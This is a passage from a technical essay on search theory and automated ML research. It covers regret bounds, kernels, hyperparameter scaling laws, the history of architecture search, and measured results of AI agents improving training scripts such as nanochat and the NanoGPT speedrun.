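Ferreira and colleagues credit the language model in Centaur with knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. In one record-setting trial, for example, it replaced a batch size of 133,143 with 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware, and switched to an attention pattern that saves memory. But over the whole run that included this trial, the language model (Qwen) made 88 of the 275 proposals and set 6 of the 24 records, a success rate of 7% compared with 10% for CMA-ES. When it made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902. The clearest benefit was consistency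 between seeds, with the standard deviation falling from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005.

### More seeds and newer models

Three seeds are too few to rank methods this close together. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.0036, the difference between their three-seed averages has a standard error of 0.0029, more than the gap between TPE and Centaur. In May 2026 Ferreira and colleagues reported results with five to eight seeds and with newer Claude models. Among them were:

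| Method | Language model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Opus 4.6 | 0.9738 | 0.0013 |
| Agent, 14 hyperparameters | Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 | 0.0029 |
| Agent, editing code | Opus 4.6 | 0.9753 | 0.0032 |
| TPE | – | 0.9755 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur | Opus 4.7 | 0.9764 | 0.0006 |
| CMA-ES | – | 0.9774 | 0.0024 |
| Centaur | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9780 | 0.0028 |
| Agent, editing code | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9800 | 0.0047 |

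The original conclusion, that classical methods consistently beat agents without a classical optimizer, no longer holds for the stronger models. With a Claude Opus model, the agent that had lost to random search now matches TPE. Centaur with Opus 4.6 still performs best, but the evidence that it beats TPE is weak. The p-value is 0.055, the lowest from nine comparisons. If no method were truly better than TPE and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value this low would occur about 40% of the time.

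The study included no Gaussian-process method, so it can't show how GP-UCB or related methods would have performed. Later models have also superseded all the language models in it. Several newer benchmarks partly address this, though on other tasks.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares search agents with numerical methods, giving both the same starting data and number of trials. The maximum score is about 1, and 70% of it depends on the average quality of the best result so far, which rewards a fast start. On tuning tasks, an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.554, compared with 0.432 for a standard GP method, 0.344 for TPE and 0.273 for random search. In a separate comparison on a single tuning task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.617, the GP method 0.585 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.509.

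Much of the agents' advantage comes from information about the inputs. When Chen and colleagues hid the names of the tasks and variables on six practical problems, the agent's average score fell from 0.595 to 0.465. They also built objectives in which only four of the 12 inputs mattered. Telling the agent which four, along with the local shape of the surface, raised its score from 0.685 to 0.872. Naming the wrong inputs removed almost all of the gain.

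Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, found that this knowledge mainly speeds up the start. They tuned neural networks on three datasets with Ax, a well-established program that uses Gaussian processes, and with their own agent, Sara, which can consult a GP. With Claude Opus 4.8, Sara found good configurations sooner, but the final results were close:

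| Dataset | Ax | Sara | Centaur | Quasi-random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 2.29 |
| Covertype | 3.63 | 3.50 | 9.36 | 10.40 |
| Dionis | 3.01 | 2.60 | 15.57 | 12.52 |

The entries are median simple regret, so lower is better. On two of the three datasets, Centaur did worse than quasi-random search, which spreads its trials evenly. Its success on the language-model task therefore doesn't carry over to every tuning problem.

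With very few trials, a searcher must rely almost entirely on prior knowledge. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials after a baseline run on each of 30 tasks, with short training runs. On a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the original researchers' reported result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41, GPT-5.5 scored 0.31, random search scored −0.03 and TPE scored −0.11. However, the benchmark counts only the last trial, even if an earlier one was better. This is unfair to random search, which would normally report its best trial and whose last trial is no better on average than its first.

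### Why 300 trials can be enough

Testing every combination of two values per hyperparameter would take 16,384 trials, or 57 days at five minutes each. The searches in Ferreira and colleagues' study ran about 300 trials, less than 2% of that number. Ferreira and colleagues also divided the range of each of the 13 numerical hyperparameters into five parts, which gives 1.2 billion cells. The methods for which they report the number of cells visited reached between 29 and 805.

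These results are consistent with the lower bounds, which concern the hardest function in the class. The experiments tested nine methods on a single function, which is evidently not one of the hardest.

The experiments cast doubt on one part of the worst case, that the surface is flat almost everywhere and has its optimum in an arbitrary spot that depends on all 14 inputs. TPE and CMA-ES would do no better than random search on such a surface, but both clearly did better, so they must have used earlier scores to find better configurations.

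A smoother class of functions also explains the result without contradicting the bound. With a long length-scale, the earlier example with 14 inputs had room for only one whole bump, so the bound did not rule out success in a few hundred trials. If the surface is roughly quadratic in those inputs, it has 120 coefficients, and 300 trials are enough to estimate the most important ones. The problem would be easier still if only a few inputs mattered. Ferreira and colleagues' comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

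It also doesn't establish how close the searches came to the optimum, which is unknown for this task. Search rules as different as TPE, a code-editing agent and Centaur ended within 0.002 of one another, which suggests that they reached the same broad basin, but they would also agree if they had all missed the same narrow peak. In the first case, if the surface is quadratic, halving the remaining shortfall would take about 1,200 trials, or four days. In the second, under the worst-case rate for ν = 5/2, it would take about 58,000 trials, or more than six months.

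The count of 300 also leaves out earlier work. Before the first trial, people had chosen the 14 hyperparameters and their ranges, written a working training script, and run many experiments. The language models had been trained on text about some of those experiments.

### Tuning small models for large ones

Even 300 full training runs are infeasible for a large language model, so engineers tune small models and carry the settings over. The best-known rule for this is μTransfer, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It rescales hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the spread of the initial weights so that their best values stay the same as the model grows. When this works, engineers don't have to run a search on the large model.

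The saving is large because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) kept tokens proportional to parameters, at 20 per parameter, in its study of DiLoCo, a method for training one model on groups of machines that exchange updates only occasionally. The paper fitted trends to results from models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used those trends to set the hyperparameters for models with 4 and 10 billion.

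One training run at 10 billion parameters takes as much compute as 17 runs at 2.4 billion or about 82,000 at 35 million. A grid with five values for each of three hyperparameters has 125 points. Running the full grid would take about as much compute as seven of the largest runs at 2.4 billion parameters, but almost none at 35 million. When fitting a trend across model sizes, the runs at the upper end therefore take the most compute, and they also provide the evidence most relevant to the large model.

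Such trends are called hyperparameter scaling laws. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes one in which the best learning rate and batch size both follow power laws. The best batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens, and the best learning rate on the number of both tokens and parameters. The researchers trained 120 language models from scratch to map the loss for different combinations of the two settings.

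That is about 11 values for each of two hyperparameters. Searching 14 hyperparameters at the same density would take 360 trillion runs, so laws of this kind cover only the few that engineers consider most important. The others keep their usual values, which can be far from the best, as Kim and colleagues found for weight decay.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model with 80 billion parameters, presents a more recent law fitted to much larger runs, which used models with about 5 and 10 billion parameters and 100 to 600 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, the model's developers fitted a surface over learning rate and batch size and took its minimum. Even a five-by-five grid at the smallest token count would require training on 2.5 trillion tokens.

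### Where the laws disagree

Despite this effort, the AliceAI developers found that their law depended strongly on the dataset used to measure the loss and on the type of formula they fitted. In the bandit model, a new validation set defines a new objective f with a different optimum, so a law fitted to one objective may give the wrong settings for another.

The AliceAI developers also compared their learning-rate prediction with a formula published for Laguna, another language model. Both teams used the Muon optimizer. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, Laguna's formula gives a learning rate of 0.00016, and AliceAI's law gives 0.00051. Laguna keeps the learning rate constant for much of training, whereas AliceAI lowers it steadily, so the developers doubled Laguna's value to make the two roughly comparable. AliceAI's value was still 1.6 times as large.

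The loss added by such an error depends on the width of the basin around the optimum. Near a quadratic optimum, doubling the error in the logarithm of the learning rate quadruples the added loss. In a broad basin, a rough law is therefore good enough, and so is a short search. In a narrow basin, the engineer would need to know the optimum precisely at a scale where almost no trials are feasible.

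*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that fitted scaling laws are not guaranteed to generalize well, even though large training runs depend on it. The paper proposes a formula for the loss with separate terms for model size, training steps and batch size. Before starting a large run, an engineer can use it to calculate the best batch size and how much a different one would raise the loss, although the answer still relies on extrapolation from smaller models.

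## Searching over architectures, training recipes and code

The kernel in the earlier bounds turns the distance between two configurations into a correlation between their scores. Two learning rates have a distance between them, but two optimizers or two ways of connecting a network's layers do not. For architectures, training recipes and programs, somebody must therefore first decide which designs count as similar. Without that decision, a searcher learns about a design only by trying it.

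### Designs with nothing in common

Suppose there are K designs, and the score of one carries no information about the others. At least one design gets no more than T/K of the T trials. If that design is better than the rest by only a small amount, of order σ√(K/T), the searcher can't tell that it is better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses this argument to prove that worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT). For normal noise, *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that it is at least (σ/8)√(KT), as long as the true scores can range over an interval at least as wide as σ. The MOSS algorithm achieves regret of order √(KT).

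The rate holds when there are at least as many trials as designs. With fewer trials, regret grows in proportion to T. For example, suppose one of 108,000 designs succeeds 75% of the time and the others 25%. By a lemma in the 2012 work, any method with 300 trials has, for some choice of the good design, at least 97% of the regret it would have if it never tried that design. With 10,000 trials, the lower bound is still 84%.

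Search is much easier if many designs are good. *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms* (Zhu and Nowak, 2020) measures difficulty by the number of designs divided by the number of good ones. If 1% are good enough, 299 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are ten thousand designs or ten billion. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves that when A designs tie for best and A is at most about half of K, the best possible regret is of order √(KT/A), up to logarithmic factors.

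The searcher must know A roughly to reach that rate. A method that is nearly optimal for 1,000 best designs has about ten times the optimal regret when there are only 10. Unknown smoothness causes the same difficulty, and the same remedy works here. Zhu and Nowak show that the extra regret almost disappears if the searcher knows the best achievable score.

### Reading the information gain on a finite set

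The maximum information gain γ_T shows whether a kernel helps at a given budget. For K unrelated designs, the most informative plan spreads the trials evenly, which gives

γ_T = (K/2) log(1 + B²T/(Kσ²))

when T is a multiple of K. Ma and Scarlett show that no kernel on K designs can exceed this. Once T is much larger than K, γ_T grows only logarithmically. While T is below K, every trial of a new design adds the same amount, ½ log(1 + B²/σ²), so γ_T is proportional to T. A regret bound of order √(Tγ_T) is then proportional to T as well and guarantees nothing. An engineer can therefore compute γ_T for the planned number of trials. If it is still rising in a straight line, the kernel has not made the designs similar enough to help.

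The usual distance between two lists of choices is the number of choices that differ. In *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, Doumont, Picheny and colleagues (2025) study heat kernels built on this count. In the simplest version, each differing choice multiplies the correlation by the same factor q. They prove that this kernel is the SE kernel applied to the choices encoded as a list of zeros and ones. They also prove that CASMOPOLITAN and COMBO, two methods that researchers had been benchmarking against each other, use the same kernel.

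Consider 120 architectures made from three choices with 6, 5 and 4 values. Take T = 100 and σ = 0.3B, as in the earlier example of the spectral effective dimension d_T:

| Factor q | Correlation if all three choices differ | d_T | Highest isolated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 108 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 86 | 0.47B |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 27 | 0.044B |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 9 | 0.0014B |

A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring designs hardly reduces the number of directions, but a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 27. About 12 of these directions are the overall average and the effects of single choices, and nearly all the rest are interactions between two choices.

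The last column gives the largest margin by which one architecture can beat 119 equal ones without exceeding the norm bound B. If three components work well only in one particular combination, that combination is an isolated peak, and a kernel with q = 0.9 rules it out unless its advantage is very small. The kernel therefore restores a guarantee only if similar designs perform similarly.

Architectures are often graphs, in which each node is an operation and each edge carries its output to another one. Ru, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Architecture Search via Bayesian Optimisation with Weisfeiler-Lehman Kernels*, compare two graphs in the following way:

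1. Count how often each operation occurs in each graph.
2. Give every node a new label that combines its own label with those of its neighbours, and count the new labels.
3. Repeat the second step, so that the labels describe larger and larger neighbourhoods. Three rounds at most were enough for typical search spaces.
4. Add up the similarity of the counts from all the rounds.

A GP with this kernel can also estimate which small patterns raise the score. On image classifiers, Ru and colleagues found that good designs often feed the input into several parallel convolutions. This kernel also builds in an assumption about which differences matter, because the GP must predict the same score for two architectures with identical pattern counts, even if their true scores differ.

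### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

Li (2026) describes a search over such a list of choices in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Two search agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find a model that detects collisions in dashcam video. In each experiment, a frozen backbone (a vision model that others had already trained) turned video frames into features, and a small encoder learned to combine the features over time.

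The space had 6 backbones, 5 encoders and 4 ways of pooling the encoder's output, which makes 120 architectures. With 3 loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings, there were 108,000 possible designs, each with another six to eight continuous hyperparameters. The agents tried 2.4% of the designs.

This search would have had little chance if the designs had been unrelated, but one choice, the backbone, mattered most. The 100 best experiments all used V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, and so did the best results among 172 configurations that Li drew at random. If six backbones are equally likely, about eight of fifty random draws will use V-JEPA 2, so random search also finds it quickly.

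The agents still did better than random search. After 50 experiments, their best average precision (maximum 1) was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. But Li starts the agents' count after the last of four bug fixes, when they had already run 7,466 experiments. A fair comparison would give both methods the same head start or none. Li also reports 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign and doesn't explain why the scores in this comparison are higher.

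The bugs violated the bandit model. For part of the campaign, the software silently ignored the chosen loss function and always used the same pooling method, so an agent could receive the score of a different configuration from the one it had picked. Another bug contaminated the test data in 8,730 experiments. The agents repaired many crashes themselves, but these bugs didn't cause crashes, and people fixed them. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 over the three days of those fixes.

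### What the 94% measures

Li's main claim is that architecture explains 94% of the variance in performance and hyperparameters only 6%, so the agents were doing real architecture search. Li sorts the 838 experiments run after the bug fixes into 12 groups, with the experiments in each group sharing a backbone and an encoder. Li then attributes differences between the groups' averages to architecture and all other variance to hyperparameters. The 6% therefore also includes the effects of seed noise, the loss function and the pooling method, which is part of the architecture.

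Such a split depends on which experiments the searcher chose to run. Suppose two architectures have average scores that differ by 0.2, and the scores within each have a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Share of runs on the better architecture | Spread within each architecture | Variance due to architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 80% |
| 98% | 0.05 | 24% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 96% |

In the second row, the searcher has found the better architecture and mostly stays with it. In the third, it tries only sensible hyperparameters. All three rows use the same architectures.

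In Li's own checks, the share due to architecture falls from 94% to 50% when the sample is 10 experiments from each of 11 groups. Among the experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explains only 3.5%. The large effect therefore comes from the choice of backbone, and the backbones differ in training data as well as design. An engineer would probably call this picking a pretrained model.

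On a second collision dataset, Li drew configurations at random to avoid the problem of the agents' choices, and found that architecture accounted for 75% of the variance. A different backbone performed best. That experiment had only 31 runs. If they had fallen into 15 combinations of backbone and encoder, differences between the groups would have accounted for about 47% of the variance on average from noise alone.

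The variance split shows that a bad backbone hurt performance a lot on this task, but not whether the agents searched well. Architecture could account for a large share of the variance just as easily if agents kept returning to bad backbones as if they discovered a good one. The comparison with random search addresses that question more directly.

### How architecture search developed

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Zoph and Le, started the modern field. Their system represented each architecture as a variable-length string, trained the corresponding network, and raised the probability of strings that led to high accuracy. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar report that this first generation of systems, which trained every candidate in full, used thousands of GPU-days.

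Two later papers compared their search methods with random search using equal compute. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the best model found by reinforcement learning was more than 1% better than the best found by random search after 20 passes over the data. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) used 450 GPUs for seven days and found that evolution and reinforcement learning both did better than random search.

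The compute needed for a search then fell sharply because researchers stopped training every architecture from scratch. Weight sharing trains one large network that contains all the candidates and scores each candidate with the weights it inherits. A whole search takes about as much compute as training one architecture, but the scores are biased, like those of the low-compute approximate trials discussed earlier.

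Li and Talwalkar asked how much the search methods contributed. Earlier papers had often allowed random search only a few evaluations, or had made it train every candidate in full. Li and Talwalkar gave it early stopping and about as much computing as a leading method. It reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS, a prominent weight-sharing method. They also checked 12 recent conference papers and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

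Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods on five datasets with an even weaker baseline, the average performance of architectures sampled at random from each method's own search space. The search method did worse than this baseline in 13 of the 40 comparisons.

They then trained 214 random architectures from the most popular space. Accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. When they trained 32 architectures with two seeds each, accuracy differed by 0.13 points on average between seeds, which implies a noise level of about 0.115 points if the noise is normally distributed. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two such architectures takes about 21 runs of each, but most papers reported only one run.

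These findings fit the idea that random search works better when good designs are more common. Experts had built the popular spaces so well that almost any design in them was good, so choosing at random could do little harm. Random search did worse in the 2017 and 2018 studies, where good designs were presumably rarer. Its success in a narrow space is therefore not evidence that it would succeed in a wide one.

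Benchmark tables made comparisons fairer and reduced the compute they need. Researchers train every architecture in a small space once and publish the scores, so a search only has to look them up. Every method is compared under the same training recipe and can be run hundreds of times with different seeds. Because the best entry is known, researchers can also compute regret directly. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) lists several such benchmarks, including some that predict scores for spaces too large to train in full, and recommends always comparing against both random sampling and random search.

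Random search is still used as a baseline. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes it as a strong one that often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices. Language-model agents now also propose architectures, either by choosing from a list, as in Li's study, or by editing the training code.

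### Training recipes and equal tuning

The different kinds of input in a training recipe affect the bound differently. Choosing among five optimizers, each with its own settings, multiplies the number of possible locations for the optimum by about five but does not change the exponent. A data mixture with ten sources adds nine continuous inputs, since the shares must add up to 1. With ν = 5/2 and B/ε = 500, these nine inputs multiply the Matérn bound by about 5 billion, ignoring constants. A learning-rate schedule is a curve, which engineers make searchable by describing it with a few numbers, such as the length of the warm-up and the point where the decline begins.

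In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the training recipe mattered more than the architecture. Adding every common trick to a plain recipe, including longer training and more data augmentation, raised accuracy by over 3 points, while the largest gain from any search method on the same dataset was 0.69 points. One of eight random architectures trained with the full recipe reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. Much of the progress that papers had attributed to search algorithms came from better recipes, and it disappeared once random architectures were trained with the same recipe.

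Both this result and Li's 94% for architecture, which it seems to contradict, depend on the range of options compared. Yang and colleagues compared similar networks trained with very different recipes, whereas Li's agents compared very different pretrained backbones.

Unequal tuning can by itself produce an apparent gain. Suppose two optimizers are equally good, and the loss across reasonable settings has a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 100 settings beats the average by about 0.025, and the best of 10 by about 0.015. Researchers who try 100 settings for their own optimizer and 10 for the rival will report an improvement of about 0.01 that doesn't exist. Untuned defaults make this worse. The customary weight decay was far too low for Kim and colleagues' model, so a new method could have beaten a baseline at that value just by using more weight decay.

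Equal compute in the final run does not guarantee equal tuning either. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave search agents four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research repositories. They then ran training with the modified and original code for up to 12 hours each and compared the results. The original code did not get the four hours of tuning, so an agent could beat it by adjusting hyperparameters alone.

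Chi and colleagues classified what the agents had changed. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure as it was and altered things like training length, checkpoints or hyperparameters. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data. These 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group, on a scale where 0.1 matches the original code and 1 is a perfect result. Some of this gap may come from differences between the agents rather than the kind of change, because more reasoning effort raised both the scores and the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure.

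### When the searcher can add inputs

An agent that edits code, like the one in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, can change things that nobody had listed as inputs. After the bug fixes, Li's agents also proposed joining the features of three backbones, which was not among the 108,000 designs. They generated more than 50 variants, and the best ranked tenth.

This freedom breaks several assumptions of the theorems:

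- **A fixed search space.** The theorems assume a box with d inputs or some other closed and bounded set. A new input changes d, the space and possibly the best configuration x⋆. Measured against the best configuration in the old space, regret can even become negative.
- **A fixed kernel with a known norm bound.** Programs have no natural distance. Changing one character may do nothing or may stop the program from running, so closeness in the text says little about closeness in quality.
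- **One noisy score per trial.** An agent that edits code can also print gradients, plot losses and read error messages.
- **A score that measures f(x).** Edited code can change how the score comes about. Chi and colleagues prevented this with an evaluator that the agents could neither see nor alter.

Adding options can't reduce the worst-case number of trials needed to come within ε of the best, because the new options may all be useless and uninformative. In that sense the lower bounds still hold, though richer feedback can reduce the number. The upper bounds no longer give a useful guarantee if the supply of unrelated programs is unlimited, because the maximum information gain γ_T then grows in proportion to T.

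The theorems also put no limit on how much better the new best configuration can be. If a search invents a better optimizer, its gain over the old optimum may matter far more than how far it still falls short of the new, unknown optimum.

### A language model as a source of proposals

No search over programs samples them uniformly. A language model proposes edits that resemble code it has seen, and the useful quantity is p, the probability that a proposal is within ε of the best. Zhu and Nowak note that 1/p plays the same role for infinitely many options as the ratio of all designs to good ones does for a finite number. It takes about 1/p proposals to get a good one and about σ²/ε² runs to check each, so the search needs on the order of

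T ≈ σ² / (p ε²)

trials. For uniform proposals on a surface with one hidden peak, p is about (ε/B)^(d/ν), and the formula gives the Matérn lower bound again. Prior knowledge helps by raising p.

If one program in 100,000 is good enough, uniform sampling needs about 300,000 proposals to include a good one with 95% probability. A language model whose proposals are good 2% of the time needs 149 proposals to reach the same probability.

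Searching with a model that never proposes a certain kind of design amounts to assuming that the best design is of some other kind. Formally, this restricts the class of functions to those for which the model can propose a good configuration. If the assumption is true, the lower bound for the wider class no longer applies, but if it is false, no number of trials will find the best design. Zhu and Nowak split regret into two parts: the shortfall of the best design in the set searched, and the further shortfall from not finding that design. Suppose the first part is 0.003, and the second is 0.01 after 100 trials and falls as 1/√T. After 10,000 trials the total has dropped from 0.013 to 0.004, and more trials can't bring it below 0.003.

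A searcher can guard against a wrong prior by making some proposals without it. If 10% of proposals are drawn uniformly at random, the language model in the example needs 165 proposals instead of 149. If the model's own proposals are never good, the search needs about 3 million, ten times as many as uniform sampling. Without the uniform proposals, it would never succeed. Li's instructions to the agents similarly required at least one idea in every round to use a backbone other than V-JEPA 2, and at least one to use an encoder other than the current favourite. Such a rule protects only against misjudging options that somebody has already listed.

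Ordinary search methods can also have hidden priors. Doumont and colleagues confirmed that some methods for searching over lists of choices do much worse when the best configuration lacks a particular structure. A benchmark whose optima happen to have that structure therefore makes these methods look better than they are. A language model raises the same concern when a benchmark resembles published work. Its proposals may be good 2% of the time on a familiar training script and far less often on a new problem.

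The value of p also depends on the target. A language model may often propose edits that improve a poor script but almost never one that improves a script experts have already optimized. If p falls by a factor of 10 when ε is halved, the search needs 40 times as many trials, the same increase as for a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and 5 inputs. Neither Li nor Chi and colleagues measured how p changes with ε.

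## Measured returns when AI agents run the experiments

Several groups have let search agents improve a training script for days at a time and published the effort and the gain. These records show how much improvement a given budget produced on a few small tasks. Estimating the theory's regret exponent from them is much harder, because the same curve can fit a search over two inputs or 20, depending on the assumption made about the unknown optimum.

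### Seven hundred changes to nanochat

In March 2026 Karpathy ran autoresearch for about two days on nanochat, a project for training small chat models. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes on a depth-12 model and found about 20 that lowered the validation loss. The gains added up and carried over to a depth-24 model. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

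The 20 changes that the agent kept reduced the time by 11%, or about 0.6% each, and the agent ran 35 trials on average to find each one. Luck alone would explain some of the 20. If all 700 changes had been worthless and the agent had kept every new best score, it would still have kept about six on average. Testing on the larger model is a useful check because the agent had selected the changes by their scores on the smaller one.

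*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reports 276 experiments and 29 kept changes for a nanochat run. That run may be an earlier stage of the same search. If so, some changes the agent had kept were left out of the final count.

In another case, described in Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model for internal company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Lütke's model presumably had more room for improvement. The gain per trial depends on the starting point as well as on the searcher, so the gains in these two cases can't be used to rank searchers.

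Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was only a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automating model design and tuning. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. Internet access takes the search outside the bandit model, in which the searcher learns only from its own trials once it starts.

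### Seventy-seven records

Karpathy's figures are totals and don't show the progress between start and finish. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, has a longer history. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. In April 2026, METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

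Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and invented ideas by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, which developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. A third of the later records were inventions.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, although one agent discovered that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months. Recent human records look similarly deep, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

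The list of records leaves out failed attempts. One contributor told METR that a record that was a 0.7% improvement had taken about 25 hours, 20 of them spent mostly on ideas that didn't work. A plot of training time against record number therefore shows how fast successes accumulated, but not how many trials they took.

### Ten thousand runs for 60 steps

Another track of the contest fixes the model, data and architecture, and counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and initial weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the company ran two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on this track. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 GPU time, equivalent to ten minutes per run on eight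 GPUs. Claude Code reduced the step count to 2,930, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990.

The search went through four stages:

| Stage | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 3,296, then 3,205 after the agents exchanged ideas | 3,100 |
| New ideas only | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second run | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Third run | 2,950 | 2,930 |

In the second stage, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the baseline. Before the last stage, the human record had surpassed both agents' results. Both agents' final versions used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had recently published. Claude Code found it only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent, which then looked up the latest contributions. People intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check what the agents were doing.

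In a curve of steps against runs, part of each drop therefore came from the agents' trials and part from trials that other people had already run.

### 153 runs without the internet

In August 2026 Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* repeated the exercise under stricter conditions. Eighteen models made 153 attempts at the same track, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. They started from a script that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim, still awaiting acceptance, was 2,600 steps.

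To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true loss was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. If the errors are normal, the 0.00141 margin between these losses implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs with different seeds.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run, including these:

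| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

The runs differ in length, but Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when all models had equal hours, experiments or output tokens. Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas. The weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad seed or a crash caused by their own bug. The stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds and, after each improvement, removed whatever had stopped helping. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

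None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this is a limit of the models or a result of the contest's design.

### Nine per cent of five months

The company Intology published a less favourable result in May 2026. Its benchmark, *NanoGPT-Bench*, measures how much of five months of human progress on the speedrun an agent can recover in about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, again without internet access. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3%. They spent most of their compute tuning hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex, but all three tended to avoid implementing them.

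The 9.3% in May and the 82% in August refer to different models, different stretches of human progress and different amounts of time, and the 82% is the best of 153 attempts. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that agents became nine times as good.

Agents have clearly improved, though. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 successive speedrun records, and they struggled even with detailed hints about what the next record had changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models' abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. All the speedrun studies above predate the models released since August, so their figures probably understate what current agents can do.

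### What the next 1% costs

In July 2026, METR proposed using money as the common unit for comparing AI agents with people. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. The horizon exists only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's.

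METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress. Two prolific contestants estimated that they spent 142 hours on six of their records, which improved the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model that examined the code and discussion behind every record estimated 10 hours for each 1%. Its estimates for the six records were lower than the contestants' estimates, and correcting for this raised the result to 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor.

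This price stayed roughly constant while the training time halved, which surprised METR, since improvements should become more expensive as the easy ones run out. The figure is uncertain, and probably too low because it leaves out research that contestants took from papers and the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year. Before record 19, when contestants were mostly importing known methods, a 1% improvement had cost about $200.

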